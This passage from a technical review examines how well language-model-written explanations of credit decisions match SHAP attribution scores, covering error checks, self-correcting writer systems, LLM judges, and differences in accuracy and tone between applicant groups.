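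To find out whether income's score is reliable for this applicant, the researchers would need to recompute it with a different reference group or different random draws and see whether the sign changed. When they altered applicants' data by about 1%, the predicted risk moved by 7.8 percentage points on average. With a model this sensitive, the smaller scores, such as −0.0092 for age, are weak evidence of any direction. But unstable scores can't explain phi-2's errors, because the prompt gave the drivers' directions in plain words and phi-2 had no information about how stable they were.

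The third explanation, that phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the scores, accounts for one error out of three. The researchers list three such beliefs: high income is good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. The belief about venture lending fits the venture error. The belief about income would have led phi-2 to the right answer, because $92,000 is well above the dataset's median of $55,000 and the income score lowered the risk. The belief about young borrowers hardly applies to a 34-year-old in a dataset where three-quarters of borrowers are 30 or younger.

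A better explanation is that phi-2 started from the verdict and presented whatever it mentioned as a reason for that verdict, since all three errors turn a favourable feature into a point against the applicant. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found the same pattern in narratives by five larger language models about refusals and other unfavourable decisions. There, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. Some errors came from prior beliefs, as when GPT-4o-mini reversed the effect of a short work record in 37 of 39 cases. Others occurred when none of the top features supported the outcome. In a third of the cases about students predicted to fail, all three top features pointed towards passing, and two of the models described strengths as weaknesses.

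This can't fully explain phi-2's output, because the loan amount was a strong and genuine reason for the verdict and phi-2 left it out. Phi-2 may have made little use of the list of drivers. Maurino lists the dataset's columns starting with age, income, home ownership, length of employment and loan purpose. Phi-2 named age, income and home ownership, then loan purpose. If the applicant's data appeared in that order in the prompt, phi-2 may have gone down the data, skipped length of employment and cited each of the other features it reached as a reason. This would explain why age appears and why the loan amount, which comes later, does not.

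The prompt's list of drivers may also have included less information about these features than the audit table suggests. The table has six rows, but the prompt included only four drivers, so at least one feature besides age was missing from the list. It may have been income, which has one of the smaller scores. If so, phi-2 contradicted a supplied direction only for the venture purpose and guessed the directions for age and income.

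Phi-2 was an unpromising choice. Microsoft's model card, *Phi-2*, warns that the model has had no instruction training, may fail to follow intricate or nuanced instructions, and has not been tested for production use. The narrative has five sentences, although the prompt specified two or three. One simple way to distinguish between the explanations would be to swap "increases" and "decreases" in the list of drivers, shuffle the applicant's data, and see which change alters the text.

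### What one case can establish

Pratama and Tseng documented one failure and state that they did not estimate how often failures occur. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, made in an earlier draft of their paper, that the narratives accurately reflected the scores. A lender can learn little more from it. Even if the applicant had been picked at random, one failure in one attempt would be compatible with any failure rate from about 2.5% to 100%, and this applicant was a demonstration case with a loan far outside the data.

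The result also provides little evidence about stronger language models. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, DeepSeek-V3 gave the right direction for 95.8% of features in 100 narratives, even though the researchers deliberately kept the worst of four runs. The point about prompts does carry over. Phi-2 received short instructions, a handful of computed drivers and explicit directions, and a lender relying on those precautions alone would have sent the incorrect narrative.

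### Three checks and a template

The researchers propose three checks that a program should run on every narrative before anyone reads it, and the audited narrative fails all three.

| Check | What it requires | Result for phi-2's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every feature in the text was among the drivers in the prompt | Fails on age |
| Direction | Each feature's stated effect matches the sign of its score | Fails on age, income and venture purpose |
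| Coverage | The text names the driver with the largest score | Fails on the loan amount |

If a narrative fails any check, the system discards it and sends a templated description instead. The researchers say that the checks need no further language model and take microseconds. This is true of comparing two lists, but the program must first work out from free prose which features the narrative names and which direction it gives each one. Other studies use a second language model for that step, and that model also makes mistakes.

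The checks are also only a minimum, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. If phi-2 had written that the $9,200 loan raised the risk and that renting raised it further, the text would have passed all three checks even though the loan amount is wrong by a factor of ten. Phi-2's invented comparison with other high-risk cases would pass too, because it doesn't state the direction of any feature. Catching these errors requires checking the values and any claims that have no counterpart in the scores.

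The template also needs some care. For this applicant, its first sentence would be something like "The loan amount, $92,000, was the most important feature and raised your estimated risk", which is more useful than anything phi-2 wrote. But the list of scores has separate entries for renting and owning, and both are positive. The applicant doesn't own a home, so the second entry means that not owning one raised the risk. A simple template would write that owning a home raised it, which is false and would seem absurd to a tenant. The program should add up the scores for the home-ownership columns before filling in the sentences, as Geng and colleagues did before ranking their features. This would also make room for another reason among the four drivers.

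Neither the checks nor the template can recover a reason that is missing from the list. If the list attributes the effect of a previous default to the loan grade, a narrative that omits the default passes every check, and one that mentions it fails the membership check. The lender has to correct the list before checking texts against it.

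## Checking narratives against the scores and correcting them

The three checks proposed in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* require a list of what the narrative claims about each feature. In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to make this list, and later studies of credit narratives use their method.

### Turning the prose back into a list

The second model, the extractor, gets the narrative, a description of the data and the names of all the features. It doesn't get the scores, so it can't copy the right answers. For each feature in the narrative, it returns the feature's importance rank, the direction of its effect, and its value if the text gives one. An ordinary program then compares each item with the attribution list.

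The results are three shares called rank, sign and value agreement, all calculated in the same way:

$$A=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\mathbf{1}[x_j=x_j^*]$$

Here $x_j$ is the rank, sign or value that the extractor found for feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the corresponding entry in the attribution list. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. $J$ contains only the features for which that item appears in the text.

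Take an invented refusal letter: "The main reason was that you use 85% of your available credit. Your income of $48,000 came next and also raised your estimated risk. You missed three payments last year, which raised it too. Your short credit history added a little more." The letter has one swapped pair, one reversed direction and one wrong number:

| Feature | Attribution list | Extracted from the letter | Errors |
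|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 1st, raises risk, 85% | 1st, raises risk, 85% | None |
| Missed payments | 2nd, raises risk, 2 | 3rd, raises risk, 3 | Rank, value |
| Income | 3rd, lowers risk, $48,000 | 2nd, raises risk, $48,000 | Rank, sign |
| Credit history | 4th, raises risk, 3 years | 4th, raises risk, no value | None |

Rank agreement is 2 out of 4, or 50%, because a single swap puts two features in the wrong place. Sign agreement is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Value agreement is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because the letter doesn't give the length of the credit history. Some later work counts an unstated value as correct, which would make the score 75%. With either method, a writer can avoid being marked wrong on a value by leaving it out.

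The swap alone would do the applicant little harm, but the reversed sign gives a false reason for the refusal, and the wrong number could lead the applicant to dispute a correct record.

### Errors by the extractor

The method depends on the extractor reading the narratives correctly. To test this, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the scores among the features before GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives, so that the texts would contradict the true list. The extractor, also GPT-4o, flagged all 60. They then ran it on 60 narratives they had written by hand, and it flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm.

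*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used Grok 4.20 as the extractor because language models tend to favour text by their own model family, and no Grok model had written any of the narratives. The researchers read 100 narratives themselves and found the extraction fully correct for 94.

A lender should worry more about errors that the extractor misses than about false alarms, because a missed error goes out in the letter, whereas a false alarm means the applicant gets a templated description instead of a narrative. Finding no misses in 60 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The test was also easy, since shuffling the scores usually produces several errors per text, and a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct letter is harder to spot.

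### Results for older and newer language models

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four language models on football, student and German credit data, with 20 cases from each and four features per narrative. The later fairness study gave five models the top three features for each of 100 refused applicants from the German data. These are the credit results:

| Test | Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
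|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 20 applicants | GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 98% | 95% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| | The researchers, by hand | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| 2026, 100 refused applicants | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| | Mistral Large (December 2025) | 72% | 81% | 90% |
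| | Ministral 14B | 70% | 68% | 92% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 61% | 96% |

In 2024, the language models were about as faithful as the people who wrote narratives by hand, but only when a detailed prompt told them to make each feature's rank and direction clear. With a short prompt containing the same data, average rank agreement across the three datasets fell from 82–93% to 64–80%, and sign agreement also fell.

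In 2026, the two smallest models did badly and the applicants were harder to write about because all of them had been refused, so the lower scores don't mean that language models got worse. A language model can easily turn points in a refused applicant's favour into reasons for the refusal, as phi-2 did. In the German data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history lowered the estimated risk. These three values caused 43% of the sign errors. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

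Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already found the same weakness in a 2024 experiment. They reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign in the list before giving it to the language models, then compared the narratives with the original list. A narrative faithful to the altered list would almost never have matched the original signs. On the credit data, Mistral Large 2 matched 21% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 34%, GPT-4o 36% and Llama 3 70B 40%. GPT-4o had made no sign errors on the true credit list, so its accuracy there depended partly on the scores matching the associations it had already learned about credit.

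Many letters can also be faulty even when the average score is high. GPT-4.1's 93% sign agreement means that its 100 letters gave the wrong direction for about 22 of 300 features. Errors can also be more common for one group than another. In the German data, GPT-4o-mini named checking-account status as the main reason regardless of its true rank. It was the true main reason for 57% of applicants recorded as men but only 38% of those recorded as women, so the model got the main reason right for 90% of the men and 65% of the women.

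### A system that revises its own narratives

A program that can find errors can also send the narrative back for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tested this on 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets including German credit. The system has up to four parts:

- **The writer**, a language model, revises the narrative. Its prompt includes the original instructions and the SHAP table.
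- **The evaluator** extracts ranks, signs and values and compares them with the table. It names the faulty feature and the type of error, but doesn't give the right answer.
- **The critic** looks up the right answer and turns it into an instruction, such as changing a feature's influence from negative to positive. In one version, a program fills in fixed instructions. In the other, a language model condenses those instructions into a shorter text.
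- **The coherence agent**, another language model, suggests changes that would make the text flow better, without seeing the scores.

All setups started from the same drafts by an older DeepSeek model, and 31 of the 100 drafts had at least one error. This is a lot, considering that average sign agreement was 96% and value agreement 99%. Most of the errors were in the ranks, where agreement was 90%. The writer then revised each faulty narrative up to twice. The table gives the number of narratives, out of 100 for each language model, that the evaluator still counted as faulty:

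| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and evaluator | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 | 67 |
| With language-model critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 44 |
| With rule-based critic | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 42 |
| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 | 149 |
| Rule-based critic and coherence agent | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 | 149 |

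The two critics performed almost identically, so the extra language model raised the cost with little benefit. Whether a critic helps depends on which model writes the narrative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could usually find the right answer in the SHAP table once they knew where the error was, but the weaker writers needed explicit instructions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote without a critic, vague feedback caused 10 of the 14 remaining failures.

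For the credit data, only 3 of the 20 drafts had errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no coherence agent, at most one still had an error after correction. It gave the wrong value for the applicant's savings, and the evaluator kept reporting the error without supplying the right value.

A critic can also give useless instructions. In one student narrative, the features appeared in the right order, but the text introduced the least important one with "most critically", so the evaluator ranked that feature too high. The critic instructed the writer to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else. The writer left the narrative as it was.

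Further revisions helped little. With the rule-based critic and up to ten rounds, the evaluators still flagged 27 of the 500 narratives as faulty. The researchers read these and found that 23 were false alarms. Narratives often describe several features as "slightly" or "marginally" important, so the extractor has to guess their order. Having five language models extract the information and vote reduced the errors for most setups, but the majority was sometimes wrong too.

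Longer narratives were harder to get right. When the researchers increased the number of features from four to eight, the drafts' rank agreement, measured by Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 91% to 75%. After two revisions it was 94%, while GPT-5 reached only 83%. Sign agreement barely changed.

These results share a weakness. Except in the voting experiments, the same language model wrote the revisions, extracted the information and produced the final score. If it misread a phrase as correct, the error counted as fixed. The researchers checked only for false alarms and relied on the 2024 test to support the claim that misses are rare.

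### What the corrections did to the prose

Adding the coherence agent removed almost all the gains in faithfulness. With it, 149 of 500 narratives were faulty after two revisions, about the same share as in the original drafts. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because these two setups kept revising narratives that had already passed the check, which gave the writer more chances to introduce errors. The other setups stopped revising a narrative once it passed.

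Most of the damage was to the order of the features. In the setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the language-model critic, rank agreement fell from 91% to 86%, but sign agreement rose from 96% to 98%. One credit narrative moved from a favourable feature to other instalment plans, which counted against the applicant, and then back to a favourable feature. The coherence agent suggested grouping the favourable features together. That would make the letter clearer, but the features would no longer appear in order of importance. This may be a good trade-off for an applicant, and a loan officer who needs the exact order can look at the attribution list. Some of the agent's other suggestions are harder to defend, such as reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense.

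The study doesn't quantify how much the prose improved. The researchers tried perplexity, but it barely distinguished drafts from revisions, so they read a sample instead. They judged that the coherence agent generally improved the wording, for example by replacing a misplaced "however" with "in addition". They didn't measure how fluency changed in the setups that removed the most errors.

In one example, a draft about a football match called one feature's effect slight and another's minor, and the evaluator couldn't tell which ranked higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the draft to use the phrases "second most impactful factor", "third most important feature" and "the fourth factor". The evaluator could then extract the order, but the narrative had become more like a list, with wording almost the same as the templated description in the Antwerp benchmark.

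*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), a study of educational data, uses a stricter check. Every cited feature must appear with its value and signed contribution, and the baseline, the contributions and a remainder must add up to the stated estimate. Every number in the text must also come from the scores. This rules out invented figures, which the extraction method can miss, but leaves the reader with about as many numbers as the attribution list.

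### Explingo's grades

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) measured both sides of the trade-off. GPT-4o wrote narratives from SHAP scores and then, with a separate prompt, graded them for accuracy, completeness and fluency. An accurate narrative contained no wrong value or direction, and a complete one gave the value and direction of every feature. Fluency was how closely the style matched a few handwritten examples. A formula calculated conciseness from the number of words per feature. The researchers rescaled each grade to a maximum of 4 and added them up.

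The data covered house prices, students, mushrooms and computer files, but not credit. The researchers varied how many handwritten examples the writer's prompt contained:

| Handwritten examples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| Five | 3.11 | 3.42 → 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |

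The completeness cell in the last row shows the fall from three examples (3.42) to five (3.29).

Adding examples to the prompt made the narratives shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate and complete. Each narrative scores either 0 or 4 for accuracy, so the average of 3.11 means that about 78% passed, compared with all of them when the prompt had no examples. The total score still rose because the gains in style outweighed the lost accuracy. A lender choosing a prompt by total score would pick one with which about a fifth of the narratives fail the accuracy check.

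Some of the fall in accuracy came from the grader, GPT-4o. In one dataset, the handwritten examples used phrases such as "the larger file size". GPT-4o had no information about typical file sizes, and in the two best-scoring setups it gave every narrative with such a phrase zero for accuracy. It also marked down correct statements about mushrooms, possibly out of caution about poisoning.

The researchers tested the grader on 50 narratives, including 16 with deliberate errors, and it agreed with human labels on 96% of the 50. But they adjusted the prompt on the same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figure is probably too high for new cases. Early versions often missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect if the numbers were correct, and these errors matter most in a refusal letter.

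### Language models as judges

Explingo's grader makes the whole judgement, whereas an extractor only reads the text and leaves the comparison to a program. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model judges explanations. GPT-5.4 rated the output of SHAP, LIME and three other methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness to the model. The study covered neither narratives nor credit, so it is only indirect evidence here.

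The researchers compared some of these ratings with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.69. They calculated it from 32 average ratings, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. This correlation could be high even if people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which explanation was better, for example if both gave high marks for clarity and low marks for usefulness. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.89 for usefulness for action to 1.00 for simplicity, with 0.39 for clarity and 0.80 for faithfulness. Each of these is based on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items correlate at 0.80 or higher one time in six.

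GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were at most weakly related to how the models behaved. The researchers removed features in SHAP's or LIME's order of importance and measured how much the prediction changed. The correlation between this change and the ratings was −0.13 overall and 0.00 for classification tasks, which include credit decisions. GPT-5.4 could hardly have done better, because its prompt named the explanation method and the type of model but gave it no way to run the model.

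Language models also disagree with one another about readability. GPT-5.4's ratings of how understandable an explanation was overall correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's, and Claude's and Mistral's ratings were uncorrelated (−0.02). A lender can use a language model to extract a letter's claims and a program to check them, but it needs to ask applicants whether they understand the letter.

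### Errors in the scores themselves

Even a perfect extractor and repair system would only make the text match the SHAP table, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say they assume is faithful to the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested that assumption by comparing the SHAP ranking with how sensitive the model's output was to each feature. The rank correlation was 0.63 on housing data and 0.29 on wine data with eleven correlated chemical features, where LIME did about as badly. Credit data also contain many correlated features, such as loan grade and interest rate.

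Correcting a narrative to match inaccurate attribution scores can introduce errors. If a score has the wrong sign but the language model describes the feature correctly, the evaluator reports an error and the writer replaces a true statement with a false one. Lenders therefore need to test the scores against the credit-scoring model before using them to check any text, for example by altering the highest-ranked features and checking that the estimated risk changes.

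## What a narrative adds that the scores do not contain

A narrative can match the attribution list exactly and still add things that aren't in it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained the refusal of the German applicant with the 70% risk, it got every sign, rank and value right. It also added a reason of its own, that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion", and advised the applicant to ask for a term closer to 18 months instead of 48, and perhaps a smaller loan. The prompt had asked for next steps, but nobody had run the credit-scoring model on an 18-month loan to see whether the risk would fall below the 25% limit. The checks in the previous section don't catch these additions because they only compare ranks, directions and values.

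### Comparing narratives between groups

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tests whether a language model's narrative depends on who the applicant is. The researchers trained a random forest on each of four datasets and left out the protected attributes (characteristics covered by anti-discrimination law, such as sex, age and race). A feature outside the model has no attribution score, so any mention of it comes from the language model.

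Only one of the datasets concerns credit. It contains 1,000 German loans, and its protected attributes were sex, age and being a foreign worker. The others cover Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B) each explained 100 unfavourable decisions per dataset in at most 250 words.

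The researchers prepared the prompt in three versions. One listed the person's true protected attributes, one left them out, and one swapped a single attribute, for example by presenting an older applicant as 25. Every prompt stated that the prediction had not used these attributes. The three versions allow five comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes listed | Any cause |
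| Two groups, attributes left out | The groups' other data |
| Same people, attributes listed or left out | Listing the attributes |
| Same people, true or swapped attribute | The attribute itself |
| Two groups' profiles, all with the same attributes listed | The groups' other data, when an attribute is visible |

For each comparison, the researchers measured sign, rank and value agreement, the features that the narrative covered, and its tone. They found 59 significant differences, of which seven were in the credit data:

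| Language model | Comparison in the credit data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Women or men, attributes listed | Main reason correct | 65% or 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 and over or under 30, attributes left out | Rank agreement | 64% or 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 and over or under 30, attributes left out | Third reason correct | 57% or 86% |
| Mistral Large | 30 and over, presented as 25 or with true age | Rank agreement | 83% or 72% |
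| GPT-4o-mini | 30 and over or under 30, attributes left out | Share of lower-ranked features covered | 3.1% or 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 and over, presented as 25 or with true age | Tone (−1 to 1) | −0.03 or 0.04 |
| Ministral 14B | Women presented as men, or actual men | Tone (−1 to 1) | 0.03 or 0.12 |

Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 appears in the table. The first three rows all result from GPT-4o-mini's tendency to name the checking account first, whatever its true rank. The differences between age groups appeared even though the ages were left out, so they must come from the applicants' other data. Hiding protected attributes from the language model doesn't prevent this kind of difference.

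The 3.1% difference in coverage is less than half a feature per narrative, because the German data have 14 features outside the top three once the protected attributes are removed.

### Protected attributes that the language model brings in

In the credit data, four of the five language models never mentioned a protected attribute, and Ministral 14B did so about four times in 100 narratives. The clearest problems were in the other datasets.

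With the students, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives for those in poor health and 1.8% for the rest. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the researchers had stated in the prompt that it was not used in the prediction. When they gave the healthier students a "bad" health rating and changed nothing else, mentions of health rose from 2% to 44%. A lender that listed an applicant's age or sex in the prompt would run the same risk of giving a false reason, which would read like an admission of discrimination.

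With the law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite and assured people that gender and race had played no part. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers presented the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The assurance is true, but it takes up some of the 250 words. Narratives with it covered 10.7% of the lower-ranked features, against 23.6% for those without it, so the people Claude reassured learned less about their own cases.

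Attribution lists and templates have no place for a feature that the model doesn't use. But fixed wording protects applicants only if a program also chooses what goes into it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models that decided on real mortgage applications and picked their reasons from nine standard codes. Each of 8,373 applications appeared twice, once with its own neighbourhood's data and once with data from a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area.

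One of the models, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The differences were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest was 2.46 reasons against 2.27. Every reason was a standard code, so an applicant who read a single refusal would have had no cause for suspicion.

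### Tone

Here are two invented explanations of the same German refusal:

- "The 48-month term raised your estimated risk the most, followed by your low account balance. On the positive side, your credit history worked in your favour."
- "The worst problem was the 48-month term, and your poor account balance made matters worse still. Even your credit history could only slightly offset these failings."

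Both give the same three features in the same order, with the same directions and the same value, so an extractor would return identical lists and both would score 100%. Yet the first might encourage the applicant to try again, and the second might put them off. Sign, rank and value agreement don't measure this difference because it lies in words that have no counterpart in the attribution list. A template's tone may be cold, but it uses the same words for everyone with the same scores, so it can't become colder because the applicant is a woman.

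To measure tone, the researchers counted words from a published list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative English words:

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{pos}}-n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of positive and negative words. Six positive and four negative words give 0.20, which is also the score of Claude's narrative about the 70% risk. The measure is crude because its makers built the word list for product reviews. "Risk" counts as negative and appears 2.4 times in the average credit narrative, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

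The clearest difference in tone was between GPT-4.1's narratives for male and female students, which had average scores of 0.37 and 0.44. Presenting the female students as male lowered their average to 0.36, and when the prompt left out sex, the gap was no longer significant. The difference therefore came from the word "male" or "female" in the prompt, not from the students' records.

The evidence for credit is weaker. No language model's tone differed significantly between actual women and men, or between actual younger and older applicants. GPT-4o-mini's tone score fell from 0.04 to −0.03 only when the researchers gave older applicants a false age, and the corrected p-value was 0.048. Ministral 14B's harsher tone towards women's profiles came from other data in those profiles. Women more often had an overdrawn account (48% against 30%), which Ministral tended to call "a red flag", but most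 of the gap remains unexplained.

The differences are also small. In a narrative with 20 words from the list, replacing one negative word with a positive one raises the score by 0.10, more than either credit difference. The choice of language model mattered more, with average scores for credit narratives ranging from 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few of the six differences in tone could be due to chance, because the design allows roughly 400 tone comparisons and the researchers corrected for multiple testing only within small batches. The researchers didn't ask any applicants whether they noticed the differences.

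In a second study, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) had five language models justify predetermined decisions, a quarter of them about credit, for people whose names or descriptions suggested different groups. It reports highly significant differences on all eight measures, including tone and length. This isn't strong support, because the test was whether the absolute difference between two texts was above zero, which it will be for almost any two texts that aren't identical. When the direction of the differences is counted, the average gaps in tone were between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, all slightly in favour of the minority or non-dominant group. Justifications averaged 17 words longer for women than for men, but 14 words shorter for Muslims than for Christians, and the gap between the religions was not statistically significant.

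In the Antwerp study, leaving protected attributes out of the prompt mostly removed the differences in tone and coverage. A lender that does this would still need a faithful language model to limit the differences that come from other data. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes left out, produced no significant difference between groups. The researchers worry that poorer institutions could not afford such models, but at the prices they list, a narrative from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost under one cent even with a 3,000-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one). Privacy is the harder obstacle, because a lender that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a smaller, less faithful model.

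### Reasons supplied by the writer

A letter might say, "You have been in your job for only eight months, which suggests an unstable income, and this raised your estimated risk." The eight months and the direction of the effect come from the attribution list. The narrative adds "which suggests an unstable income," which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call an assumption. Their prompt told the language model to include such reasons.

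Since the scores can't confirm an assumption, the researchers tried to measure how plausible it was. The extractor summarised the assumption about each feature in a separate sentence, and a small language model, Llama-3-8B, calculated the sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder to predict. The researchers expected unreasonable claims to be less predictable than reasonable ones. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

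The idea was tested on 47 assumptions rewritten to sound unreasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 and fell for five, so the measure worked well on this set. One of the five was about students' social lives, where either the original or the rewritten claim could be true.

The measure failed in the previous section's experiment with reversed lists. There the narratives had to justify odd claims, so the assumptions should have become less plausible, but on the credit data their average perplexity fell for three of the four writers:

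| Writer | True list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 112.0 | 120.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 112.8 | 100.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 85.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 86.0 | 74.7 |
| The researchers, by hand | 91.2 | Not tested |

A second small language model gave the same pattern. This is partly because the writers sometimes restored the sensible direction and then gave a sensible reason for it. They also tend to find something reasonable to write about almost any claim, whereas the researchers' rewritten assumptions were deliberately silly. Perplexity measures familiarity, so a familiar sort of sentence such as "Young people are careless with money" would probably score well, although a lender should not want it in a letter.

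### Should a letter include assumptions?

A narrative's assumptions can make a reason easier to understand. Many applicants who read that eight months in a job raised their risk will wonder why the lender cares, and a narrative can explain that a short time in a job suggests unstable income. A loan officer can also check the assumption, perhaps by asking whether the job is permanent. There is no direct evidence of this benefit, because neither the surveys by Martens and colleagues nor the later reader tests compared the same narrative with and without its assumptions.

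The main objection to the narrative is that it gives unstable income as a reason, which the credit-scoring model does not consider. If the applicant sends proof of a permanent contract, they have addressed that reason, but the estimate won't change because the model's input for length of employment is still eight months.

The reason given in the letter may also hide a less acceptable one. In the German data, older applicants tend to have been employed for longer, so a short time in a job may partly stand in for youth, even in a model that isn't given age. Citing "unstable income" would then make an effect of age look innocent. The policy letter *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) warns that when several explanations are plausible, lenders can choose one that hides such indirect discrimination or shifts responsibility onto the borrower.

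Explanatory text may also reassure readers regardless of its content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's electricity use. Adding a narrative to the data, SHAP scores and accuracy figures didn't help readers judge how far off a forecast was (39.2% correct with it, 41.7% without). In a separate test with placebo texts, any text raised readers' stated confidence. The readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so these results are only a reason to run the same test with loan applicants.

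A lender could keep most of a narrative's benefit by having its staff write one reason per feature and using the same wording for everyone, for example, "Lenders generally see a short time in a job as a sign of less certain income." This presents the reason as a general view among lenders, not as an account of how the model works. Some scores have no such reason. In the German data, a "critical" credit history often lowered the estimated risk, and in such cases the letter should give only the direction of the effect.

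## What professionals and non-professionals make of credit narratives

Most readers in the studies so far were lay people or language models. Lenders' staff, such as loan officers deciding on borderline applications and analysts reviewing the model's output, also read explanations. They know more about risk than applicants do, so they may be harder to satisfy and quicker to notice mistakes.

### Mortgage narratives rated by two groups

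In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) compared professional and non-professional readers. They built three pipelines using loan records from Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from American lenders. The first used XGBoost and SHAP on tabular data. The second used a graph neural network, which makes predictions from connections between cases, and GNNExplainer, which picks out the connections and features that mattered most. The third combined tabular and network data.

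Three language models wrote the narratives. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the much larger DeepSeek R1 70B had extra training for the task, while the commercial model Gemini 2.5 had none. The researchers ran automatic checks on narratives from all three pipelines. Credit-risk professionals and non-professionals then judged narratives from the combined pipeline on eight dimensions relevant to decisions.

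How well the narratives were grounded in the evidence varied more with the choice of pipeline than with the choice of language model. Zandi and colleagues conclude that the limit on quality is how the evidence is represented. A lender with poor narratives should therefore look at what goes into the prompt before paying for a better model. However, the pipelines differ in data, credit-scoring model and explanation method all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

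The result seems to conflict with the Antwerp fairness study, where sign agreement on the same applicants ranged from 61% for GPT-4o-mini to 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But that study gave every model the same kind of evidence, so it could only find differences between models. Zandi and colleagues also trained their two open models for the task, which may have narrowed the gap.

The narratives reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about the direction of their influence. Phi-2 and GPT-4o-mini had the same weakness. Zandi and colleagues point out that this may matter when a lender has to give reasons to a refused applicant, because a reason that names the right factor but gives the wrong direction is false.

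Professionals applied stricter standards of evidence than non-professionals. Similarly, in surveys by Martens and colleagues, data scientists were harder to convince than lay readers. A lender that tests its narratives only on the public will probably overestimate how well they satisfy its own staff. A lender also can't count on applicants to notice an unsupported claim.

### Fraud analysts who moved from plots to text

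Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report what happened when analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, started using such texts in a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The report covers fraud detection, not credit, and has no controlled comparison of plots with narratives.

A boosted-tree model scores each customer on 280 features. For customers who score above a threshold, the system passes the ten features with the largest SHAP scores to a language model, which runs on the bank's own hardware to keep customer data inside the bank. The prompt requires a fixed structure of red flags, reasons and references to the evidence. The language model may cite only the ten features and must not speculate.

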